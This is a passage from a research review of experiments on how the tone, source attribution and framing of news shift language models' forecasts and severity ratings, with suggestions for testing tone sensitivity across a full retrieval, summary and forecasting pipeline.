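Hu and Zhao also ran a test that comes close to changing the tone of real text. They deleted every sentence containing a word that a standard dictionary of opinionated language marks as strongly subjective. Compared with deleting only the rating, this raised accuracy from 33.9 to 35.9 percent for GPT-4, from 34.2 to 36.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, and by only about half a percentage point for GPT-5.

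Hu and Zhao take the gains as evidence that removing opinions helps models think independently, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the filter deletes facts along with opinions. In a sample report on the software company Oracle, it removed a plain list of its products and a sentence on the terms of its TikTok deal. Second, the grading rewards caution. A model that called every stock neutral would be right 40 percent of the time, more often than any model in the study. If the filter made GPT-4 move a fifth of its ratings from bullish to neutral, its expected accuracy would rise by 2 points even if its judgment did not improve.

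### Real news and frontier models

Searches up to early December 2026 found no repeat of Khaybullina's test with frontier models (the most capable available) or with real news. A repeat using real announcements would need much more careful writing than the invented ones did, because the wording of real announcements carries a lot of information. In *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*, Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025) found that the text of 138,000 releases was as informative about share returns on the day of the announcement as the earnings surprise.

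Experiments on trading are a poor substitute. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether altering financial news in several ways, including its tone, changes a trading agent's decisions, but it gives no separate result for tone. Decisions to buy or sell can also hide changes in the underlying forecast. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls on large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, 97 percent of the results were unanimous recommendations to buy. An alarmed article could lower a model's probability by several points without changing such a recommendation. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, agents sold 31.4 percent of their holdings after bad headlines and 31.2 percent when the headlines were hidden, so changing only the tone of the headlines would be unlikely to have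 a visible effect on sales.

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, did measure the probabilities models gave after receiving real news. They used 111 questions about Ukraine from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. On the 65 questions about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a city by a given date, adding English-language news and other material raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts of Russian success by 2.4 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by 1.4. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias. Khandoga and colleagues attribute the bias to the wording of the English coverage, which they describe as dominated by Russian offensives, and to the absence of Ukrainian sources.

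Their design can't separate the two, because each added source brings new facts as well as new wording. The English condition also added a price chart, a war map and comments from traders. They report that when this material pushed forecasts toward Russian capture, the push was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. But only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved Yes, so the market prices must mostly have drifted down. Any upward push would therefore usually have been wrong, whatever caused it.

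Some evidence suggests that irrelevant context can move the stated probabilities of much stronger models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the probability that an AI bubble would burst within five years, in prompts that mentioned investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic, gave a probability 6.5 points lower when that company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others, even with its reasoning set to the maximum. The gaps for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were 2.3 and 3.2 points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias toward their own maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a small one in the opposite direction. The prompts varied the company but not the emotional tone, so the results don't show how large a tone effect would be. They do show that neither general ability nor extended reasoning guarantees that a model will ignore irrelevant details when it makes a forecast.

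## What other experiments on wording and emotion add

In Khaybullina's earnings experiment, upbeat and gloomy comments greatly changed some small models' answers. Other researchers have tested related questions, often on newer and larger models. None gave a model matched versions of a news item in different tones and then asked for the probability of a future event. The closest experiment changed the wording of headlines and measured how severe the events seemed. Others measured probabilities or forecasts but changed the source of a claim, the form of the request, or the outlook that the instructions gave the model.

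### Headlines and severity ratings

Zhou and Zhang followed their audit of Chinese headlines with an experiment, published in November 2026. They wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was objective, one had a negative verb, one combined emotional wording with an approximate number, one took a positive angle, and one used a passive construction. Four Chinese models rated each headline five times, using five-point scales for how severe the event was and how misleading the headline was.

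The table gives the changes in severity, in points. The first two columns compare the emotional and positive headlines with the objective one. The third comes from 29 pairs of published headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline. The last column gives the share of the severity bias that disappeared when the models also read the article.

| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Published manipulative headline | Bias removed by the article |
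|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 | 64% |

All four models gave higher ratings with the emotional headline than with the positive one. The difference was 1.05 to 1.40 points, more than a quarter of the scale's range. Real and invented events gave similar results, so the models' prior knowledge of the real events probably doesn't explain the effect.

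The published headlines affected severity ratings less than the ones written for the experiment. The models may have detected the manipulation and partly corrected for it. DeepSeek rated the manipulative headlines 1.32 points more misleading than the objective ones, the largest gap of the four models, and its severity ratings rose the least. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a tester could look for one by asking a forecaster, in a separate conversation, whether an article seems slanted.

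Severity ratings measure how bad an event is rather than how likely it is, which is what a forecast estimates. After an alarmed headline, a model could rate the cracks in the Halden bridge as more severe and still give the same probability that the bridge will open before July 1. Severity ratings also can't be converted into probabilities, since a rise from 3 to 4 in severity might go with a rise of 20 percentage points in a related forecast, or with none.

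The emotional headlines changed the tone and also replaced an exact number with an approximate one. A vague number can make an event seem worse than the exact one would, so the rise of 0.65 to 0.88 points is a joint effect of emotion and vagueness. The headline with a negative verb would be a cleaner test, but Zhou and Zhang report its effects on misleadingness, which rose by 0.33 to 1.06 points.

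The experiment produced 16,591 responses, but they concern only 60 events, and the averages have no confidence intervals that account for differences between events. A small human study in the same paper roughly indicates how wide those intervals would be. Twenty people rated headlines about the 30 real events, and the increase in misleadingness from a negative verb had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between events. If the models' severity ratings varied as much, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for DeepSeek's 0.65, and from about −0.6 to just below zero for LongCat's −0.34. The direction of the effect would probably stay the same, but we could conclude little from the differences between the models.

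### What the article adds to its headline

The severity bias shrank by 54 to 80 percent when the models read the article as well as the headline, though some remained in every model. If the effect of the emotional headlines shrank by the same percentages, it would be 0.16 to 0.35 points.

Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with emotion. If the headline gives "nearly half" and the article gives "17 of 40", the model can correct its estimate of the damage while remaining just as sensitive to alarming wording. The article also adds relevant facts, so the rating depends less on the headline. Both effects are good reasons to give a forecaster more than headlines.

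However, the experiment varied only the headline. An alarming headline often comes with an alarming article, and reading that article could strengthen the effect. A tester could check this by writing a neutral and an alarmed version of both the headline and the article, keeping every number the same across versions, and running all four combinations.

### "Someone said that"

Jhang measured probabilities, as a forecasting test would, but varied the source of a piece of information instead of its tone. Each item had a description of a scene, a statement that might be true of it, and two extra sentences, one making the statement more likely and the other making it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, and news of a nearby water-splashing festival should weaken that conclusion. The model gave a probability without an extra sentence and, in separate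 conversations, with one. The extra sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, its settings and a way of calling it, on 120 or 240 items. With the wording "you learned", the probability moved in the expected direction by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. Using "someone said that" instead reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points (about 11 to 37 percent) in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, any difference was too small to distinguish from zero. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reduction was 4.1 points at both low and high reasoning effort.

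Some reduction is reasonable, because the person speaking may be wrong. Let q be the probability of the reported claim before anyone mentions it, and r its probability afterward. If the report matters only because it makes the claim more or less likely, then

movement after hearsay / movement after learning the claim for certain = (r − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that the Halden bridge will open late. It also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the welders are on strike, and that a strike would raise the chance of a late opening to 66 percent. If it learns for certain that there is a strike, its forecast should rise by 36 points. If an unnamed person mentions a strike, and the forecaster then considers one 81 percent likely, its forecast should rise by 28 points, to 58 percent. The second rise is 21 percent smaller than the first, which is about the same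 as GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss in the experiment. The model therefore behaved roughly as though anonymous claims of this kind were right four times in five, which is not unreasonable.

The forecast moves in the opposite direction only if r is lower than q, meaning that the report makes the claim *less* likely than it was before anyone mentioned it. This would make sense if the source were a known liar, but "someone" gives no reason to think so. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people say "someone said" when they don't believe a claim themselves. That could justify a larger discount, but it would justify a reversal only if the phrase were evidence against the claim.

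In one strange case, the scene involved college football players, and the extra sentence claimed that they were all 10 years old. When "you learned" introduced the claim, a version of Gemma 4 lowered its probability for the statement from 80 percent to 0. When "someone said that" introduced it, the model raised the probability to 100. Disbelieving the absurd claim would justify staying at 80 percent, but not becoming more certain.

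Reversals became more common with hearsay in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports both rates. For example, the rate rose from 16 to 22 percent for the small model OLMo-2-7B and from 8 to 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of movement as well as its size, but chance could also explain this. The probabilities before and after the extra sentence come from separate runs, so they differ partly by chance. If the average movement shrinks and the noise stays the same, more individual movements will go the wrong way. Between 45 and 77 percent of the reversals after "you learned" were no larger than 10 points. GPT-6.1 Sol is much less noisy (its repeated answers differed by 2.3 points on average), but its reversals rose only from 22 to 28 out of 240.

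In a test of tone, changing "you learned" to "someone said" counts as changing a fact, for the same reason that deleting "the contractor says" does. The experiment still shows that a few words can change current models' stated probabilities by several points. It can't show whether those changes were too large, because nobody has worked out how much each sentence should have changed the probabilities.

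*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models with up to about 30 billion parameters accepted false claims, such as that London is the capital of France. It used 3,462 claims, expressed in 19 kinds of wording that included hearsay, sarcasm, poetry and emotional appeals. A model counted as persuaded only if it affirmed the false answer and rejected the true one. Commands such as "Remember that", formal language, appeals to authority and the tone adults use with small children were especially persuasive, while hedged claims and reports of other people's beliefs were especially unpersuasive. Larger models tended to resist more. The models could check these claims against facts learned in training, but they can't do that with last week's news, so its wording may sway them more easily.

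### Asking for five estimates

Jhang also asked the model for five probabilities instead of one, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. In the table, an extreme answer is at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent. Movement is the average shift in the expected direction after "you learned", in percentage points.

| Model | Movement, one estimate | Change with five estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates |
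|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | −2.5 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | +0.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | −3.7 | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | −2.3 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | −7.9 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | −13.7 | 42.0% | 4.9% |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations. The four larger models in the table lost little movement, but Qwen3-8B lost 43 percent of its movement and OLMo-2-7B lost 68 percent. The format also made reversals more common in those two models. Many sentences that had not changed the single estimate now moved the average, sometimes in the wrong direction.

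This could mislead someone trying to make a forecaster robust. If a small model's tone effect halves when it gives five estimates, the format may seem to have removed half of a bias, but the response to relevant facts may have halved too. The tester should measure both effects in each format and compare the tone-to-fact ratios. Using the estimate with the highest weight instead of the weighted average may also help, since it moved further in the right direction in 14 of the 15 configurations. Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

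### A story in place of a forecast

The prompt can affect a forecast even when the news stays the same. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same article summaries with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a careful forecast. The narrative prompt asked for a short film script set just after the question's resolution date, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event and the probability their models had given it. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did well at predicting award winners by writing a scene about a family watching the ceremony.

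The script made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 models on the main set of 334 questions. These are some of the Brier scores, based on the median of five forecasts per question:

| Model | Direct prompt | Narrative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

On another 130 questions, the script made 10 of the 12 models worse. On the main set, it worsened o3's score by 0.063. If o3's direct forecasts had been exactly right, they would have had to shift by a typical 25 percentage points across the questions to worsen the score that much.

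Lu concludes that fictional framing can reduce accuracy, but the prompts differed in much more than style. The direct prompt told the model to start from how often similar events happen, list arguments on both sides, check its answer, and aim for a low Brier score. The narrative prompt limited the script to 150 words and said that the characters' models were never wrong. It also required a verdict on whether the event had happened, with a probability on the same side of 50 percent as the verdict. Any of these instructions could have hurt the forecasts. The word limit probably isn't the full explanation, because o3 can reason before it starts writing. With the script, two versions of Claude Sonnet gave about 50 percent to events that happened about 80 percent of the time, so the demand for infallible characters didn't make every model overconfident.

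The 12 models came out between mid-2024 and June 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, and forecasting systems built on later models can match skilled people. A story prompt might reduce a current forecaster's accuracy less, or not at all, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to systems in use in late 2026. It also doesn't estimate the effect of an article's tone.

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, also changed the request, slanting questions about law, finance, medicine and robotics toward a right or wrong answer. Under their strictest score, a model passes a case only if it answers every version correctly, and they report that a model can have high average accuracy yet pass almost no cases. However, a yes/no case has about 63 versions, so a model that answered 95 percent of them correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about 4 percent of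 cases. Noise alone would also cause failures in a tone test that required every version of an article to give nearly the same forecast.

### Emotion in the instructions

Some researchers have left the information unchanged and told the model what to feel or hope for. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, had language models combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. In one experiment, the prompt began with "You have a more positive outlook on the future market", or the same sentence with "neutral" or "negative". The positive outlook led to lower unemployment forecasts, and to higher growth forecasts around turning points in the economy. The negative outlook led to higher inflation forecasts.

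The model changed each forecast in the direction that would be good or bad for the economy, depending on the prompt, so it evidently didn't just raise every number when the prompt was positive. But a model told to have a positive outlook is following instructions when it forecasts lower unemployment.

The evidence is also thin. Ren and Wang show the results only in charts, with no effect sizes or statistical tests, and the abstract of their draft still has placeholder text. The forecasts are single figures, such as a growth rate, rather than probabilities. They cover quarters going back to 1999, so the model may have reproduced outcomes from its training data.

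In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested four models for wishful thinking, the human tendency to overestimate the chance of what one wants. Each model received an estimate from a simulation, such as a 50 percent chance that a team would win, and then gave its own probability. In some versions, the model played a character who wanted or feared the outcome. The scenarios involved a hurricane, American football, quidditch (the sport from the Harry Potter books), and balls drawn from an urn.

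Most combinations of model and subject showed no clear wishful thinking. The two clear cases both involved sports and characters with a name and background. When the simulation gave 50 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 66.5 percent for a football result the character badly wanted and 40 percent for one the character badly wanted to avoid. DeepSeek V3 answered 62.5 and 33 percent for quidditch. These gaps are large, at 1.1 and 1.2 in log odds. None of the four models showed the effect with the urn, where they often calculated the answer explicitly.

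When the simulation gave the feared quidditch result a 75 percent chance, DeepSeek V3's forecasts averaged 26 percent. This is so close to 25 percent that the model may have given the probability of the opposite result. Testers who see a shift that large should read the model's answers before attributing it to emotion.

In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella used the urn again with more models. They told each model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it, and in some runs they added "You feel really hopeful about the outcome". Three models then favored the outcome the character wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61.5 percent to the wanted draw and 38.5 percent to the unwanted one, and Claude Opus 3 gave 65.7 and 35.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning showed a much smaller gap, 52.5 against 45 percent. Gemini, Opus and GPT-4.5 also gave more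 than 50 percent when the hopeful character had nothing at stake.

The models were instructed to imitate a biased person, so their answers may only reflect that role and don't show that the models would make the same error in their own forecasts. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the information they had to judge was a number with no emotional wording.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, induced emotion less directly. A model first imagined and described a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money over time because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 per draw and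 make money over time. Players have to learn which decks are profitable from their wins and losses.

Emotion had no consistent average effect on how well the four main models played, across sizes from about 4 to 20 billion parameters and several agent designs. This differs from the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, in which mood affected how quickly people learned. Anger did affect how some models chose decks, but in different directions. With one simple agent design, it made two Qwen models try fewer decks in the first 10 rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier. Anger made gpt-oss-20b settle later. None of these changes clearly led to better or worse play in the next stage of the game.

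The null result is weak evidence that the models were immune to emotion. With 18 games per condition, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the scattered anger effects may also be due to chance, because the experimenters looked at several outcomes in many combinations of model and agent, although the effect on Qwen2.5-7B's early choice of deck was strong (p = 0.0003).

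The results in this group, positive or null, do not establish how a forecaster responds to an article's tone. A gloomy article is about the event being forecast, so its wording may seem to be evidence. An instruction to feel hopeful instead tells the model how to behave, and an imagined angry scene has nothing to do with the cards in the gambling task. That task is closer to the experiments in which sad stories changed people's estimates of unrelated risks.

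### Direction, size and fuller context

The headline experiment supports the prediction that alarmed wording will make models judge a situation as worse and positive wording will make them judge it as better. A tester can reasonably state this prediction before collecting data.

None of these experiments measures how much tone shifts a probability. The hearsay results still help in planning such a test, because they show how much the effect of a small wording change varies between items. If tone effects vary as much and each question has two articles, a tester would need about 150 questions for GPT-6.1 Sol and 310 for Qwen3-8B to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 2 percentage points. The Iowa study's 18 games per condition, or a few dozen headlines, would be far too few to detect a shift of that size.

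Giving a model the article along with the headline is easy and seems worth doing, since it reduced the severity bias in all four models that Zhou and Zhang tested. The evidence is strongest for cases where the headline is vague or exaggerated and the article is precise. It remains unclear whether adding the article helps when its wording is as alarming as the headline's.

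## Testing a whole forecasting system and reducing its sensitivity

Most of the experiments described so far gave the loaded wording directly to the forecasting model. In a complete forecasting system, a search must first find the article, a model must rate it as relevant, and another model may summarize it. Each step can strengthen, weaken or create a tone effect, so a result for the forecasting model alone may not hold for the whole system.

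### Where to insert the tone-matched versions

A tester can insert the versions at several points in the system and compare the effects of tone. The easiest way is to start at the end, by giving the forecasting model the full articles, and then move back one step at a time. Suppose the alarmed and reassuring articles about the invented truce produce forecasts 0.51 apart in log odds when the model reads them in full. The gap is 0.30 when it reads summaries instead, and 0.40 when the articles must also pass the relevance rating. In this system, summarizing removes about two-fifths of the effect, and the rating step restores some of it by treating the two versions differently.

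| Stage | Where the versions go | What to record | What might reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Into a fixed collection of articles, one version at a time | The article's rank and any later searches | Retrieving more articles |
| Relevance rating | Into the list of search results | The rating and whether the article passes | Rating a plain list of the article's facts |
| Summary | In place of the source article | The tone and facts of the summary | Asking for a neutral summary that keeps hedges and sources |
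| Forecast | In place of the summaries | The probability | Neutral rewriting or changes to the model |
| Combination | Into one, some or all of the articles | The final probability | One forecast per article, then the median |

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) rewrote passages that a search had returned in emotional and sarcastic tones, though they tested reading comprehension rather than forecasting. A tester using a commercial news service can likewise insert the versions after the search, by writing code that swaps in the chosen version whenever the service returns the original. Testing the search itself requires a collection of articles that the tester controls.

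The tester should also change a fact at every point where they change the tone. If a summary leaves out the number of ceasefire violations, the forecast will become less sensitive to the facts as well as to the tone, and someone who tested only tone would mistake this for an improvement.

### Search and relevance rating

Many systems use dense retrieval, which turns the query and every article into lists of numbers and returns the articles whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that this method often favors documents that are short, repeat themselves, match the query's exact words or put the relevant information near the start, even over the document that contains the answer. An emotional rewrite can change all of these features by accident. For the query "Halden bridge opening date", a hopeful version that replaces "opening date" with "big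 day" may rank lower because it has fewer matching words.

An article's style may also affect its retrieval rank. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) both cite earlier evidence that dense retrieval favors formal writing. An emotional article might therefore rank lower than a dry one, though plenty of alarming news is formal. Both papers also discuss a preference for text written by language models. If a journalist wrote the neutral version and a model rewrote it to sound alarming, a difference in rank could come from the change of writer. The same model should therefore rewrite every version, including the neutral one.

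After the search, a model rates each article's relevance. Tone could plausibly affect these ratings, though nobody appears to have tested this. Zhou and Zhang's models rated events as more severe after emotional headlines, and a severe event can easily seem more relevant. Halawi and colleagues' system rates only the title and the first 250 words, which is often where a journalist sets the tone.

A small difference in ratings can matter because an article either passes or fails. Suppose a search returns equal numbers of alarmed and hopeful articles. If 60 percent of the alarmed ones pass but only 45 percent of the hopeful ones do, 57 percent of the articles that reach the forecaster are alarmed. The forecaster also loses any facts that appeared only in the rejected articles, one of which may have been the only article to mention that replacement joints had arrived in Halden. Even a forecasting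 model that ignored tone would therefore give a gloomier forecast.

If an agent chooses its own searches, framing can also affect its forecast by changing what it searches for. After reading that June 20 "looms", an agent might search for "Halden bridge delay" instead of "Halden bridge opening" and find different facts. Comparing the searches logged after each version would show whether this happened.

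### Whether summaries keep the tone

There is some evidence that summaries remove emotional language. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to write summaries that people prefer, which is a standard kind of training for chatbots. After this training, the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores was 30 to 40 percent lower. Since variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance from the average fell by only 16 to 23 percent, so most of the differences in tone would have survived.

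In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), the same group compared summaries with their source texts in eight languages. Sentiment variance fell by 25 percent in English and by 38 percent in Hungarian.

There are two reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. One paper attributes 82 percent of the suppression to a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, while the other attributes 62 percent to it. A stronger penalty should also keep the sentiment variance close to its earlier value of 0.210, but the reported variance falls to 0.073 under the strongest penalty, which the explanation doesn't account for. Still, three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the newer ones more neutral.

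Other results suggest that summarizing can add emotion as well as remove it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American radio network NPR. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each interview and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model. Negative interviews got neutral summaries in 9 to 13 percent of cases, and neutral interviews got negative summaries in 7 to 9 percent. Changes from positive to negative or the reverse were very rare.

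Some of those changes may be labeling errors, since a borderline text could get a different label without a real change in tone. The models were also small or old, and the best known was GPT-3.5. Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment reduced the rate of changes only from 21.9 to 21.0 percent, or by about nine interviews.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with human-written ones. One human summary said that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary of the same article said that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the human writers did, particularly in politics, where about 53 percent of the human summaries were framed. However, framing here includes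 selection and omission as well as emotional wording. Because the models' summaries were compared with human summaries rather than the articles, a model may also sometimes have copied the journalist's framing.

A tester therefore can't assume that a summary protects the forecaster from tone. Summarizing the same articles with a neutral prompt and a tone-preserving prompt would show how far the forecast depends on the tone of the summary. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) includes one prompt for a factual, neutral summary and another with the instruction to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article". *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) has a prompt in which the model lists an article's morally loaded words and then keeps as many as possible. The summaries would need the same fact checks as any other rewrites.

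### What added news does to a forecast

News can make forecasts better or worse for many reasons other than tone. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from forecasting and betting websites, 25 in each of six fields. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

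| Field | Without news | With news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Accuracy over all six fields fell only slightly, from 64 to 62 percent. The changes within fields are uncertain too, because a change of 14 points is only three or four questions per model, and the models all answered the same questions.

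Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but at least one of the scores can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly. If its probabilities agreed with its Yes and No answers, its Brier score could be at most (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/25 = 0.34, but the reported score is 0.40. The calculation may have used a model's confidence in No as its probability of Yes. Testers can avoid this mistake by asking for the probability of Yes every time.

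Karkar and Chopra describe one case in which news apparently turned a correct No into a Yes. The question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered No. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150 percent, it answered Yes, but no such rise happened in time. They call this "rumour overweighting", meaning that the model gave too much weight to talk of a possible policy and too little to how slowly governments act.

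However, the full record of the model's answers in their appendix doesn't match this account. There, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.42, and the answer is No both times. The rise is still large, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.3. But the model had also learned from the news that tariffs had reached as much as 145 percent. Going from 145 to above 150 percent is a much smaller step than the model had been considering, so a good forecaster would also have raised its probability.

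The word "likely" also conveys more than tone, because it indicates how probable someone thinks the rise is. To isolate tone, a tester would keep "likely" and the 145 percent figure in every version and change only whether the article sounds alarmed or calm.

Another case from the same paper shows a clearer overreaction. Two trading days before the deadline, the model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 would close above 6,050. Its forecast rose from 0.34 to 0.54 after it read that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that analysts had raised their targets. From 6,000, the index needed to rise 0.83 percent in two days. If daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the probability of that is about 0.28. The upbeat language may have contributed to the error, but so may poor arithmetic, and there was no calmly worded version of the news for comparison.

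### Controls for the whole system

Lu and Zhang ran several controls that researchers can reuse in a tone test. They used 500 resolved questions and three forecasters built on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the basic forecaster, running the same question again changed the probability by 0.06 on average, and 12 percent of the forecasts crossed 0.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Even with five runs per version, the estimated effect of tone on one question would have a standard error of more than 3 points.

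Adding five articles that covered the topic but favored neither outcome raised the average forecast by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the forecaster. More relevant news seems to have raised the forecasts by itself, so every version of the input in a tone test should contain the same number of articles. If the alarmed version of an article passes the relevance rating and the hopeful version fails, the forecast may change only because one input has an extra article.

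Lu and Zhang also attributed the same articles to a major news agency, an obscure website or a common outlet. The amount the forecasts moved differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between these sources. Alarm from a usually restrained agency is better evidence than alarm from an outlet that sounds alarmed about everything, and a forecaster that ignores the publisher can't tell the two apart. Testers could check for this by attributing the same alarmed article to each kind of outlet, although a strong model may know far more about outlets than the small ones Lu and Zhang tested.

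### One forecast per article

Systems usually combine several forecasts, but this does little to reduce the effect of tone if every forecast uses the same articles. Taking the median of five forecasts reduces random variation, but if an article's alarmed tone has raised all five, the median rises too. The correction that Alur and colleagues use to move forecasts away from 0.5 can also enlarge the effect. Multiplying log odds by 1.5, for example, raises a tone effect of 0.51 to 0.77 and enlarges the fact effect by the same factor.

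Lu and Zhang instead had the model make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. This improved the basic forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to removing the upward bias that comes from reading many articles together.

They didn't test tone, but the median should help when only one article is emotional. With seven forecasts, changing one can move the median only as far as the next forecast above or below it. If all the articles have an alarmed tone, nearly all the forecasts will rise and the median will help little.

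The same feature can hide important facts. Suppose only one of six articles reports that the Halden contractor has gone bankrupt. The forecast from that article gives a late opening a probability of 0.95, while the others stay near 0.30. The median also stays near 0.30, even though the bankruptcy is the most important news. Forecasts made from one article each also can't combine facts from different articles, such as a cracked joint in one and a steel shortage in another. A tester should therefore measure the fact effect with the changed fact in one article as well as in all of them.

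Separate forecasts improved the model's score, but it still did worse than the 0.159 it scored without any news. Strong models use news much better, so their results could be quite different.

### Telling the model to rely on base rates

Lu and Zhang's second forecaster had a prompt that stressed base rates (how often similar events happen) and told the model to discount speculative coverage. Its Brier score with news was 0.184, compared with 0.250 for the basic forecaster. Lu and Zhang say the prompt halved the upward bias. The average forecast was 0.33 without news, 0.49 with news and the basic prompt, and 0.39 with the new prompt. Only 15 percent of the events happened, so the average forecast's excess over the actual rate fell by less than a third, from 0.34 to 0.24.

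The prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because this forecaster also read fewer articles and applied a stricter relevance threshold. A tester would need to change the prompt and the threshold separately.

A prompt can also lower the average forecast without reducing the effect of tone. If it lowers the log odds by the same amount after the alarmed and hopeful articles, the difference between them stays the same. Prompts about base rates take little effort to write and are worth testing, but the test has to compare versions of the same article that differ only in tone.

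### Adjusting the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can try to change its response directly. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally linked to one concept. They found a feature associated with positive sentiment in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and turned it up or down while the model read about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts. For each alert, the model predicted whether the company's share return would be positive or negative.

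The unaltered model gave positive answers 67.6 percent of the time. This rate fell gradually to 58.4 percent as the feature was turned down, and rose to 77.4 percent when it was turned up. A simulated strategy that bought shares after positive answers and bet against them after negative ones did slightly better with the feature turned down. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to their variability, rose from 4.24 to 4.51.

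Prompts did much worse. When Chen and colleagues told the model to be less optimistic, the share of positive answers fell to between 0 and 0.2 percent. The strongest prompts in the two directions reduced the Sharpe ratio to 0.28 and 1.67.

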